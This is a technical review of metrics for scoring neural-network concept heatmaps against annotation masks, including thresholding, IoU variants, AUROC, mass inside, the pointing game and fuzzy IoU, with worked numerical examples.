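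One study compared four ways of scaling a heatmap. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and sets the highest value to 1. A second method divides by the maximum and leaves negative values negative. A third replaces the maximum in min-max scaling with the 90th percentile, to limit the effect of unusually high values. The study's own method subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum, so that one very low cell can't raise all the others. On photographs of birds from CUB, the average localisation accuracy of one training method was 60.6 per cent with min-max scaling, 65.4 per cent after division by the maximum, 58.1 per cent with the 90th percentile and 67.9 per cent with the study's own method. The metric picks the best threshold for each version, so a better choice of threshold would not have removed these differences. However, choosing the percentile for the new method requires images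 with annotated locations.

### One threshold per image or one for all

Scaling each image separately effectively gives each image its own threshold on the original values. Network Dissection instead uses one threshold for the whole dataset. A weak response then stays weak, which is right for an image without the concept. But a faint, well-placed response to a distant bird's leg may fall entirely below a threshold set mainly by close-ups.

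If no pixel in a heatmap reaches the threshold, the mask is empty. When the concept is present, an empty mask has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0, the same as a mask in entirely the wrong place. When the concept is absent, an empty mask is correct, but the IoU formula gives 0/0, so the evaluation needs a rule for scoring it. Suppose a concept appears in 20 of 100 images, and the masks have an IoU of 0.5 on each of those and are correctly empty on the other 80. Leaving out the undefined cases gives a mean IoU of 0.5, counting them as 1 gives 0.9, and counting them as 0 gives 0.1. A paper that reports a mean IoU without stating its rule for empty masks omits a choice that could affect the score more than the difference between methods does.

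Network Dissection adds up the intersections and unions over all images before dividing. An image where both masks are empty adds nothing to either sum, so it doesn't produce an undefined IoU of zero over zero. However, large regions dominate the pooled score. For example, in a close-up, the map and the annotation might together cover 10,000 pixels and share 8,000, while in a distant shot the concept covers 100 pixels and the map's mask is empty. The mean of the two IoUs is 0.40, but the pooled IoU is 0.79.

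The two kinds of average can also favour different thresholds. *Affordance2Action* (2026) reports both for heatmaps that show a robot which part of an object to use. The mean IoU per image was highest at a threshold of 0.1, and the pooled IoU at 0.2. The scores at these two thresholds differed by only fractions of a percentage point, but raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the mean IoU from 28.5 to 15.8 per cent. *AutoThreshold* (2026), which trains a model to choose a threshold for each image, cautions that a score averaged over images is not interchangeable with one computed over a whole dataset, even when both have the same name.

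### Enlarging before or after the cut

We have to enlarge a coarse heatmap to the size of the annotation mask, and the result depends on whether we do this before or after applying the threshold. Suppose a single cell, 32 pixels wide, has a value of 1, its neighbours are all 0, and the threshold is 0.9. If we enlarge first by bilinear interpolation, the values fall quickly away from the cell's centre, and only about 20 pixels stay above the threshold. If we threshold first, the cell stays at 1, but enlarging it blurs its edges, so we need a second threshold. Setting that to 0.5 leaves about 630 pixels. The mask's size therefore depends on how far the cell exceeds the first threshold if we enlarge first, but only on whether it does if we threshold first.

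Network Dissection enlarges the heatmap before cutting it into a mask, while Net2Vec cuts first and then enlarges the mask. However, Net2Vec reverses this order for the example masks in its opening figure because the results look smoother, so those masks are made differently from the ones used to compute its scores.

A similar choice arises when a method squashes its raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, noticed that Net2Vec enlarges before squashing, which gives pixels at the edge of a region too much weight during training. They enlarge after squashing instead. The order also affects where the edge of the finished mask falls. Suppose the centres of two neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, their raw scores are 8 and −2, and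 the final cut is at 0.5. Enlarging first puts the edge about 26 pixels from the centre of the stronger cell. Squashing first puts it at about 18 pixels, because the sigmoid turns 8 into almost exactly 1, so a very strong response puts the edge in almost the same place as a fairly strong one. The eight-pixel difference hardly matters for a whole bird, but it is most of the width of the ten-pixel leg from the earlier examples.

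### Lower thresholds, different labels

The threshold affects how well a mask fits a given concept and, in Network Dissection, which concept a channel gets as its label. La Rosa and colleagues tested the effect on labels in 100 random channels, lowering the threshold in steps from the top 0.5 per cent of values to the top 50 per cent. As the masks grew, colour labels became more common and object labels rarer.

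They conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation, so looking only at the highest values gives a partial picture. They reject the simpler explanation, that large masks just suit large concepts, for two reasons. Colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their shares of the labels moved in opposite directions. The mix of labels also differed between the highest and lowest values even when the two ranges were equally large.

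The first reason is weak because pooled IoU depends on the share of all the pixels that a concept covers. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent of the pixels, while the same pixels are split among hundreds of object names. By the chance formula, an unrelated mask over half the pixels would score about 0.08 against an average colour, but only 0.005 against an object that covers 0.5 per cent. Colours would therefore gain from a lower threshold even if the added values were pure noise. The second reason is better because it holds the size of the range fixed.

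Their main experiment goes further. It sorts each channel's non-zero values into five ranges, makes a mask from each range, and finds the formula of up to three concepts that fits each mask best. They call a range "unspecialised" if its label is one that untrained networks also produce, such as "black or blue or grey". The results for a ResNet were:

| Range of values | Mean IoU | Unspecialised | Predictions changed by removing the range |
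|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has by far the best IoU and the least informative labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, a later paper by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), reports the same pattern, with IoU falling from 0.22 in the lowest range to 0.07 in the highest. Choosing a threshold by maximising IoU would therefore tend to select the values that are least informative about the channel.

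The middle ranges are better evidence for La Rosa and colleagues' reading, because almost none of the labels there are default ones. One channel matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in every range, but in more specific settings as the values rose. The researchers inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that about 85 per cent had unrelated labels in different ranges, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

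The last column shows that the network uses the values Network Dissection discards. Removing the top 0.5 per cent of values changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, about as many as removing range 2, 3 or 4. This doesn't mean that a weak response matters as much as a strong one, because ranges 2, 3 and 4 probably contain many more cells.

La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that lower values tend to surround the objects that higher values mark. Lowering the threshold on a map for "boat" may therefore add the water around the boat, and the mask cannot show that the network responded differently to the boat and the water.

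## Can a heatmap be scored without choosing a threshold?

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single threshold by averaging scores over many thresholds, using only the order of the pixel values, or summing the values. All of these approaches still need an annotation mask, and each involves choices that affect the score about as much as a threshold would.

### Averaging over many thresholds

The most direct approach is to compute IoU at every threshold and plot the results. The area under this curve is the average IoU over the range. For a heatmap M scaled to run from 0 to 1 and an annotation mask L,

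area = ∫₀¹ IoU(t) dt,

where IoU(t) compares L with the pixels at which M is at least t. Kuroki and Yamasaki trace the idea to an earlier metric called Visual Explanation Accuracy, and a later section describes a study of skin lesions that uses the same curve.

In the ten-cell example from the previous section, map A responds only inside the concept, but faintly in half of it, while map B responds strongly to the whole concept and also responds outside it. The IoU averaged over the thresholds 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.58 for A and 0.72 for B. The average over every threshold from 0 to 1 is 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B.

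B's lead depends on the scale of the values. Using only thresholds between 0 and 0.3 would give A 0.83 and B 0.50. Taking the square root of every value, which brightens the faint cells without changing the ranking of the cells, gives A 0.67 and B 0.57 over the full range. Nobody knows whether an activation of 0.2 means a fifth as much "leg" as an activation of 1, so we have little reason to prefer the original values to their square roots. The area also favours maps whose values are close to 0 or 1, because a map scores 1 only if its mask matches the annotation at every threshold.

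Kuroki and Yamasaki avoid the dependence on scale by averaging over shares instead of values. They keep the top n per cent of the pixels, compute the IoU, and vary n. Only the order of the pixels then matters, but the size of the concept affects the result heavily. Suppose the concept covers a share c of the image and n runs from 0 to 100. With a perfect ordering, the mask first fills the concept and then spills out of it, and the area is

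ideal area = c · (1/2 − ln c).

For a map that has nothing to do with the concept, averaging the chance formula from the previous section gives

unrelated area = c/(1 − c) · (1 + c · ln c/(1 − c)).

| Share of the image the concept covers | Area for a perfect ordering | Area for an unrelated map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.43 |

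An unrelated map scores 0.31 on a concept that fills half the image, because almost any mask overlaps a region that large. A perfect ordering scores only 0.17 on a concept that fills a twentieth of the image. The average raw area over a dataset therefore depends heavily on the size of its concepts. Kuroki and Yamasaki's measurements on Broden show the same pattern, with ideal and random areas averaging 0.220 and 0.056 for objects, but 0.089 and 0.015 for object parts.

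Their remedy is Normalized Region Accuracy, or NRA:

NRA = (area − area of a random map) / (area of an ideal map − area of a random map).

An unrelated map scores about 0, a perfect ordering scores 1, and a map that tends to avoid the concept scores below 0. Maps A and B both score 1, since both rank the concept's four cells first. (If a concept fills the whole image, the ideal and random areas are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.)

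Kuroki and Yamasaki used NRA to test their own method, CE-FAM, which combines a network's channels into one map per concept and layer. They compared it with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two methods that use CLIP to pair a concept with single channels. Each method supplied up to four candidate maps for a concept, ranked by how strongly the method associated them with it. The results for a ResNet with 50 layers on Broden were:

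| Method | NRA, best of four | NRA, top candidate | Hit rate, best of four | Hit rate, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.361 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.334 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.105 |
| WWW | 0.278 | 0.180 | 0.114 | 0.048 |

The "best of four" columns use the annotation to pick the candidate with the highest NRA. Someone who needs the explanation has no annotation, so the "top candidate" columns are closer to what they would see. In those columns, even CE-FAM's average score is less than a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect ordering.

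These figures are averages of four category means, so Broden's 11 colours together count as much as its 584 objects. With the best of four candidates, CE-FAM scored higher than CLIP-Dissect on objects (0.459 to 0.327) but lower on colours (0.294 to 0.393). Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and combining many adds noise.

CLIP-Dissect and WWW leave some concepts without any channel, and Kuroki and Yamasaki exclude those concepts from the two methods' NRA averages. The hit rate includes them. It is the share of all samples with an NRA above 0.5, so a missing map counts as a failure. The two measures can rank methods differently. On a smaller ResNet trained to recognise scenes, WWW had a higher mean NRA than CE-FAM (0.379 to 0.338) but a much lower hit rate (0.091 to 0.221). For materials, WWW's mean NRA was 0.496 and its hit rate 0.011, presumably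 because it had matched very few material concepts to channels.

The hit rate also brings a threshold back, though it now cuts the scores instead of the pixels.

### Using only the order of the pixels

A simpler approach is to take the K highest-valued pixels in the heatmap, where K is the number of pixels in the annotation mask, and report the share r that fall inside the mask. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call this score relevance rank accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Because the selected region and the mask are the same size, r equals the precision, the recall and the Dice score, and the IoU is r/(2 − r). Their heatmaps explain a network's answers to questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, so they are closer to class heatmaps than to concept maps, but the calculation is the same.

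*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cut to voltage signals, where the "mask" is the stretch of time that a disturbance affects. Chen and colleagues argue that matching the sizes makes IoU a measure of where a map responds, not of how large an area a threshold keeps. This seems right, but the size of the target still affects the score. For eight of their fifteen kinds of disturbance, almost every method had an IoU of about 0.997, because the disturbance took up most of the signal. Two masks that each cover 90 per cent of a signal must share at least 80 per cent of it, so their IoU can't fall below 0.8. Chen and colleagues sensibly also report averages over the other seven kinds.

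A size-matched cut still uses a threshold, which is set by the size of the annotated region. A radiologist looking at a heatmap for "bone spur" doesn't know how many pixels the spur covers, so they could not draw the mask that was scored.

Ties are a practical problem because Grad-CAM and similar methods set negative values to zero, which can leave large areas with the same value. If the annotation covers 4,000 pixels and the map is positive at only 1,000, the other 3,000 selected pixels are tied at zero, and which ones are selected depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. The flat whole-bird map in the earlier nuthatch example has the same problem, since the legs fill 2 of 12 equally bright cells. Picking 2 of the 12 at random gives an average r of 0.17. Breaking ties from the top of the image down would probably select the head and give 0.

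Another order-based score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), compares every pixel inside the annotation with every pixel outside it:

AUROC = (1 / (n_in · n_out)) · Σ_p Σ_q s(p, q).

Here p runs over the n_in pixels inside the concept and q over the n_out pixels outside it. The term s(p, q) is 1 if the heatmap is higher at p, 1/2 if the two values are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel inside the concept has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half. A heatmap unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5, whatever the concept's size.

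AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision instead. It goes through the pixels from the highest value down and records the precision each time the recall rises:

AUPRC = Σ_i (R_i − R_{i−1}) · P_i,

where P_i and R_i are the precision and recall after step i. An unrelated map scores about c, the share of the image the concept covers.

AUROC and AUPRC can disagree about small concepts. On the 49-cell nuthatch image, the two maps for "legs" score as follows:

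| Map | IoU | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Two cells, one of them on the legs | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The whole-bird map has a high AUROC because the leg cells are brighter than all 37 background cells. These easy comparisons outnumber those with the 10 cells elsewhere on the bird. A map that only separates a bird from the sky can therefore have a high AUROC for any small part of the bird. AUPRC is a better choice for small parts because background pixels with low values don't affect it.

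Maps A and B from the ten-cell example both score 1 on size-matched overlap, AUROC and AUPRC, even though a viewer might barely notice the two faintest concept cells in A. Scores based on order can show whether some threshold would separate the concept from the rest of the image, but not whether a viewer would find the concept by looking at the heatmap as displayed.

### AUROC for whole images

The best-known use of AUROC in concept research compares images instead of pixels. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduces INVERT, a method for naming channels. INVERT usually averages a channel over its grid, which gives one number per image. The AUROC is then how often an image with the concept has a higher number than an image without it. The channel is labelled with the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that has the highest AUROC.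 INVERT only requires data on which images contain each concept, so nobody has to outline the concepts.

Bykov and colleagues were partly responding to the very small IoUs in Network Dissection, which leave it unclear whether a label is better than chance. AUROC has a fixed chance level and a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test. But the test is valid only if the concept was chosen in advance, and INVERT picks the highest-scoring concept from a list that can exceed a thousand. If a concept appears in only five images of a large dataset, an unrelated channel's AUROC will typically be about 0.13 above or below 0.5. The highest AUROC among a thousand such concepts would be about 0.87 by chance. INVERT reduces this problem with a setting that excludes concepts found in too small a share of the images. Bykov and colleagues found that without this setting, the highest scores usually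 went to narrow concepts.

INVERT and Network Dissection often give a channel different labels. Bykov and colleagues compared them on a ResNet trained to recognise scenes:

| Stage of the network | How the label was chosen | Mean AUROC | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Highest AUROC | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Last | Highest IoU | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| Second to last | Highest AUROC | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Second to last | Highest IoU | 0.55 | 0.012 |

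In the second-to-last stage, the labels with the best IoU are barely better than chance at distinguishing images. For one channel in that stage, "car" had the best IoU and "ocean" had the best AUROC. "Ocean" had an IoU of 0, although pictures of oceans were among those that activated the channel most. Bykov and colleagues take such cases as evidence that IoU is limited. Another explanation is that AUROC across images measures only detection, and the channel may help detect an ocean even if its strongest responses fall elsewhere in the image. A later section describes a basic test that AUROC fails even as a score for labels.

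Where the correct label was known, INVERT recovered it for 73 to 87 per cent of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, against 19 to 20 per cent for Network Dissection. However, those neurons produce one number per image and no map, so Network Dissection had nothing to localise. On two segmentation networks, which produce a value for every pixel, the methods were close. INVERT recovered 98.8 per cent of the labels on one, against 95.1 per cent for Network Dissection, and both recovered 95.2 per cent on the other.

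### Mass inside

Unlike the order-based scores, mass inside uses the strength of the response. It is the share of a heatmap's total value that falls in the annotated region:

mass inside = Σ_{p in L} M(p) / Σ_p M(p).

All of map A's value lies inside the concept, so it scores 1. Map B has 3.4 of its total 5.2 inside the concept, so it scores 0.65. This reverses their order under the IoU average, because spillover lowers mass inside but faint coverage does not. The same formula has several names, including the energy-based pointing game, relevance mass accuracy and attribution localisation.

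A map with a single bright pixel inside the concept also scores 1 on mass inside. Kuroki and Yamasaki consider this a defect and use mass inside only as a reference beside NRA. Arras and colleagues defend the lack of a coverage requirement, since a trained network may rely on only part of an object, and IoU would penalise a map that showed this correctly. Mass inside can therefore be used to check whether a model's "striped wing" response strays onto the background, but not whether the map shows the extent of the wing.

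Faint values spread over a large area can sharply lower mass inside. Suppose a concept covers 2 per cent of an image, and its map has a value of 1 there and 0.05 everywhere else. The map looks almost perfect and its AUROC is 1, but only 29 per cent of its mass is inside. The score therefore depends on which value counts as zero. Adding 0.1 to every cell in the ten-cell example lowers A's score from 1 to 0.80 and B's from 0.65 to 0.61.

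Evaluators also have to decide how to handle negative values, since the formula assumes there are none. Chen and colleagues take absolute values, which makes evidence against a prediction count the same as evidence for it. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging a heatmap's three colour channels into one map without negative values. They reported the best result for each explanation method and metric, which shows every method at its best but is harder to do without annotations to identify the best result.

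An unrelated map's expected score is c, the fraction of the image the region covers, so large regions inflate mass inside just as they inflate the raw IoU area. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) tested class heatmaps against boxes around objects and left out images in which the box filled half the image or more, on the grounds that such objects were too easy to locate. This removes the worst cases, but an unrelated map would still score about 0.45 on a box that filled 45 per cent of the image and 0.05 on one that filled 5 per cent.

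Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, applied mass inside to concepts. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. At one layer they kept only the part that lies along a concept's vector, so the resulting map explains the role of a single concept, such as "wheel" or "eye", rather than the whole output. They used Broden's masks to compare several kinds of concept vector in an object detector.

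Net2Vec's vectors had the most mass inside for most concepts, at least in their best layer, as expected since Net2Vec trains them on annotation masks. For "plant", though, PatCAV did best. PatCAV is a variant of the concept activation vector designed to be less sensitive to noise in the activations. For ordinary concept activation vectors, accuracy at separating images with the concept from images without it did not correlate with mass inside.

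Mass inside still measures alignment, not faithfulness. Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own comparison, and Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, notes it for localisation scores in general.

Even without thresholds, the choice of metric can decide which method wins. In Kuroki and Yamasaki's comparison on Broden, with the best of four candidates, the order of CE-FAM and CLIP-Dissect depended on whether the same maps were scored by mass inside or NRA. On colours, CE-FAM won by mass inside (0.169 to 0.156) but lost by NRA (0.294 to 0.393). On materials, it lost by mass inside (0.147 to 0.170) but won by NRA (0.375 to 0.350).

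### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the location of a heatmap's highest value. If that pixel lies inside the annotated region, the image counts as a hit, and the score is

hits / (hits + misses)

over all the images. Maps A and B both peak in cell 1, so both are hits. Nothing else in the map matters, and B would still be a hit if its other nine cells were scrambled.

A randomly placed point would score c on average, but this is too weak a baseline for photographs, where the object is often in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well. A fair test therefore includes the centre point as a baseline, or uses images like theirs, in which objects appear at random positions.

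The coarse grid can also turn a correct response into a miss. After the map is enlarged, its peak usually sits near the centre of a cell. If a leg 10 pixels wide runs straight down a cell 32 pixels wide, it covers the centre in fewer than half of its possible positions. So a map that picked the right cell would miss the leg more than half the time, unless the evaluator allowed a margin around the annotation.

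The table below compares the scores on the ten-cell example, where c is again the share of the image that the concept covers.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Unrelated map | What raises the score | What has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the IoU curve, by value | 0.50 | 0.60 | Varies with the map and with c | A strong, even response to the whole concept and little elsewhere | Which thresholds give the good masks |
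| NRA | 1 | 1 | About 0 | Ranking the concept's pixels first | Strength of the response |
| Size-matched overlap (r) | 1 | 1 | About c | Having the K highest values inside the concept | Strength, and the order within the top K |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | About 0.5 | Ranking concept pixels above other pixels | Strength of the response |
| AUPRC | 1 | 1 | About c | Having few outside pixels among the highest values | Strength of the response |
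| Mass inside | 1 | 0.65 | About c | Having little response outside the concept | How much of the concept the map covers |
| Pointing game | 1 | 1 | About c, or more if objects are central | Having the peak inside the concept | Every pixel except the peak |

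## How can overlap be measured when the boundaries are graded?

Heatmaps are graded, but every score so far has compared them with an annotation mask that puts each pixel either in or out. Such a mask poorly represents an animal's neck, which belongs partly to the head and partly to the body. Fuzzy overlap extends IoU to locations that belong to a region only to a degree, so it accepts graded heatmaps and graded annotations without a threshold. Its weakness is that it treats a heatmap's values as degrees of membership, although a network's activations have no natural scale.

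### Fuzzy sets

The idea of a fuzzy set comes from electrical engineering. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, observed that many classes people use, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1, have no precise rule for membership. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, whereas a fuzzy set gives each thing a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.2 for the number 10 and 0.95 for the number 100. Zadeh later described a fuzzy set informally as "a class with unsharp boundaries", a description that fits a neck well.

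An element's grade in the intersection of two fuzzy sets is the smaller of its grades in the two sets, and its grade in the union is the larger. Zadeh showed that, as with ordinary sets, the union is then the smallest fuzzy set that contains both, and the intersection is the largest one contained in both.

To get an IoU from this, we add up grades instead of counting pixels. If M(p) is the heatmap's value at pixel p and L(p) is the annotation's grade there, then

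fuzzy IoU = Σ_p min(M(p), L(p)) / Σ_p max(M(p), L(p)).

When both maps contain only zeros and ones, the minimum is 1 where both masks cover a pixel and the maximum is 1 where either does, so the formula gives ordinary IoU. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) uses the formula as the soft version of IoU for class heatmaps.

In the ten-cell example, the annotation is 1 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 elsewhere. For map A, the minima add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 and the maxima to 4, so the score is 0.50. For map B, the minima add up to 3.4 and the maxima to 5.8 (4 plus the 1.8 that falls outside the concept), so the score is 3.4/5.8, or 0.59.

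These scores are very close to the areas under the IoU curve, 0.50 and 0.60, because both metrics combine the same masks. Summing the minima gives the same result as thresholding both maps at every level and summing the intersections. Fuzzy IoU therefore sums the intersections and unions over all thresholds before dividing, while the area under the curve averages the IoUs calculated at each threshold.

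Size also limits fuzzy IoU, as it does ordinary IoU, so fuzzy scores for small and large concepts are no more comparable than hard ones. When the annotation is binary, the earlier formulas for the highest possible score and the chance level still hold, with the heatmap's mean value replacing the share of pixels its mask covers. A heatmap with a mean value of 0.2 can score at most 0.25 on a concept that covers 5 per cent of the image, and an unrelated heatmap with that mean would score about 0.04.

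### The product form

People who train segmentation networks also use a "soft IoU", but usually a different one. Training works by adjusting the network in whichever direction improves a score, which is easier with a smooth formula, so they multiply the two values instead of taking the smaller:

product IoU = Σ M(p)·L(p) / (Σ M(p) + Σ L(p) − Σ M(p)·L(p)).

The product form also equals ordinary IoU on two binary masks, but it scores a fuzzy region below 1 even against itself. If the heatmap and the annotation are both 0.5 everywhere, the min/max form gives 1, while the product form gives 0.25/(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25), or 1/3. Zadeh's paper already contains the reason, which is that the product of two grades never exceeds the smaller grade, and is below it whenever both are strictly between 0 and 1.

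A map that agrees perfectly with the annotation gets a low score, and some other maps score at least as high. For example, in an invented strip of five cells, an annotator is sure about the first three and unsure about the last two, so the annotation is 1, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3.

| Heatmap | Product form | Min/max form |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 (an exact copy) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 (the copy, cut at 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

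The product form gives a higher score to the map that discards the grading. Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023) show in *Jaccard Metric Losses* that this happens generally. If each pixel's value can vary independently, the score is highest when pixels are set to 1 where the annotation's grade exceeds a certain level and to 0 elsewhere, which reintroduces a threshold that nobody chose.

Their repair starts from the total disagreement between the maps, D = Σ |M(p) − L(p)|, and defines a loss, which is a quantity that training tries to make small:

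loss = 1 − (Σ M(p) + Σ L(p) − D) / (Σ M(p) + Σ L(p) + D).

For any two numbers, their sum minus their difference is twice the smaller, and their sum plus their difference is twice the larger, so the fraction equals the fuzzy IoU. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is a mathematical metric. It is zero only when the maps are identical, it is the same whichever map comes first, and the distance between two maps is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The product form is not a metric, because it can give identical maps a nonzero distance.

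The detour rule is useful for evaluation as well as training. If two annotators' graded masks have a fuzzy IoU of 0.8 with each other, any heatmap's fuzzy IoU with one mask must be within 0.2 of its fuzzy IoU with the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested the repaired loss by training a network on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. With ordinary labels, the two losses are identical, and the network reached a mean IoU of 74.4 per cent. With labels blurred at the edges, it reached 75.6 per cent using the repaired loss and 74.1 per cent using the product form. This gap of 1.5 percentage points is larger than the variation between runs, though the fall from 74.4 to 74.1 is within it.

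The product and min/max formulas give the same score whenever either map contains only zeros and ones, because multiplying by 0 or 1 gives the same answer as taking the smaller value. Maps A and B therefore score 0.50 and 0.59 under both. Most concept datasets have yes-or-no annotations, so the choice between these two formulas matters only when the annotation is graded too.

A more problematic variant replaces the plain sums in the product formula's denominator with sums of squares. Hamzaoui and colleagues describe it as widely used under the name Tanimoto distance. It gives 1 for identical maps but breaks the detour rule. On the ten-cell example it gives A 0.58 and B 0.77, even with a yes-or-no annotation, so a paper that reports "soft IoU" needs to print the formula. Even the formula may not be enough. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024)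 prints IoU in the min/max form but applies it to thresholded heatmaps, which makes it a hard metric.

### Where a graded annotation could come from

One way to grade an annotation is to ask several people for outlines and grade each pixel by the share who included it. If two of three annotators put a pixel in the neck, its grade is 0.67. Hamzaoui and colleagues show that this method assumes annotators are equally reliable and each pixel can be treated separately from its neighbours. A careless annotator in a group of three can therefore add 0.33 to the grade of any region they wrongly include.

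An algorithm called STAPLE is meant to avoid this by estimating each annotator's reliability, but its result depends on how much background the image has. When the background is very large, every annotator appears highly reliable at leaving pixels out, so the algorithm treats any pixel that someone included as probably right. Its yes-or-no version then approaches the union of all the outlines. Hamzaoui and colleagues instead propose finding the graded mask with the smallest total squared distance from the annotators' masks. One version of their method uses 1 minus the fuzzy IoU as the distance, which background pixels don't affect.

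Some evidence suggests that graded labels carry useful information. In *Dice Semimetric Losses*, Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023) trained networks on medical scans and got better Dice scores from soft labels, such as averages of several annotators' labels, than from hard labels made by majority vote or by picking one annotator at random. But a label that helps a network learn isn't necessarily the right standard for judging a heatmap.

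The share of annotators also differs from what Zadeh meant by a grade. He called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical" because their imprecision comes from the lack of a sharp criterion, not from chance. If the instructions tell every annotator to end the head at the jaw, they will agree perfectly and the neck will get grades of 0 and 1, although the boundary between head and neck is as gradual as before. If one annotator in three mistakenly marks a pixel that is plainly sky, that pixel gets a grade of 0.33.

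Blurring the edges of a single outline takes less work. Wang, Ning and Blaschko treat a pixel as part of the boundary if any pixel in a small square around it has a different label, and mix that pixel's label with an even spread over all the possible labels. Focusing on edges makes sense because one of their networks labelled 82 per cent of all pixels correctly on ADE20K, but only 48 per cent of those near a boundary. The method assumes that the uncertain band is equally wide everywhere, and someone has to choose its width. With a square 11 pixels across, every pixel of a leg 10 pixels wide counts as boundary, so nothing in the annotation is fully "leg".

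A smoother version would set the grade by distance from the outline. If d is a pixel's distance from the line, positive inside and negative outside, and w is how far the uncertainty extends on each side, the grade could be

L(p) = 1/2 + d/(2w), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The distance rule assumes that the annotator's line runs through the middle of the uncertain zone and that membership fades evenly on both sides. With w set to 8 pixels, the centre of the same leg gets a grade of only 0.81, so a heatmap that responds there at full strength is penalised. The rule works much better for a soft boundary between two large regions, such as a neck, than for a thin part with crisp edges.

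### Soft pointing and soft distance

Karagoz and colleagues also give soft versions of other metrics. Their soft pointing game is

Σ M(p)^α · L(p) / Σ M(p)^α,

where the exponent α controls how much the highest values dominate. With α = 1 this is mass inside. As α grows, everything but the peak fades away and the score approaches the ordinary pointing game. Map A has no response outside the concept, so it scores 1 for any α. Map B scores 0.65 at α = 1, 0.76 at 2, 0.89 at 4 and 0.98 at 8. The score is unaffected by halving the whole heatmap, but taking the square root of every value has the same effect as halving α. Someone still has to decide how much more a bright pixel counts than a dim one.

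Overlap scores ignore how far away a mistake is. The Hausdorff distance, a hard metric, finds the point in either mask that is farthest from the other mask and reports that distance. Karagoz and colleagues soften it to

(1/K) · Σ_g Σ_p M(p) · d(g, p),

where g runs over the K pixels of the annotated region, p runs over the whole image, and d is the distance between them. Lower is meant to be better. As printed, the formula has a serious problem, because dimming a heatmap lowers its distance. On the ten-cell example, map A gets 2.6 and map B gets 10.9, but a map that matches the annotation perfectly gets 5.0, and a blank map gets a perfect 0.

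Dividing by the heatmap's total value removes the advantage that dim maps had, and gives 1.3 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.25 for the perfect map. But a map that lights up only cell 2 would then get 1.0, lower than the perfect map's score, because a cell near the middle of the concept is closer to the rest of it than the cells at its ends are. So the corrected formula measures how central the response is, and can't show whether the response covers the concept.

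### Heatmap values are not degrees of membership

Zadeh's original paper calls his grades "precise, albeit subjective". A person judges how well 10 belongs among the numbers much greater than 1 and gives it a grade of 0.2. A value of 0.2 in a concept map is one activation divided by another, not a judgement that the pixel is one-fifth leg. Taking the smaller of this value and an annotator's grade therefore compares two quantities that have no common unit.

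Halving every value in map B lowers its fuzzy IoU from 0.59 to 1.7/4.9, or 0.35, well below A's. Plotting software usually stretches the colours over each map's own range, so the displayed picture would not change. Against a yes-or-no annotation, scaling down a map that overlaps the concept always lowers its score.

Scaling every map to a maximum of 1 would undo the halving, but it would make the whole score depend on the cell with the highest value. Suppose the value in cell 1 of map B were 2 instead of 1. The map's values would be higher inside the concept and unchanged elsewhere, but scaling would halve the value of every other cell and lower the score from 0.59 to 0.45.

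Scaling also does not determine the shape of the scale. The table shows the fuzzy IoU of A and B after various changes to their values, each applied to both maps.

| Change to the values | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Square each value | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Take the square root of each value | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Divide each map, and the annotation, by its total | 0.54 | 0.49 |
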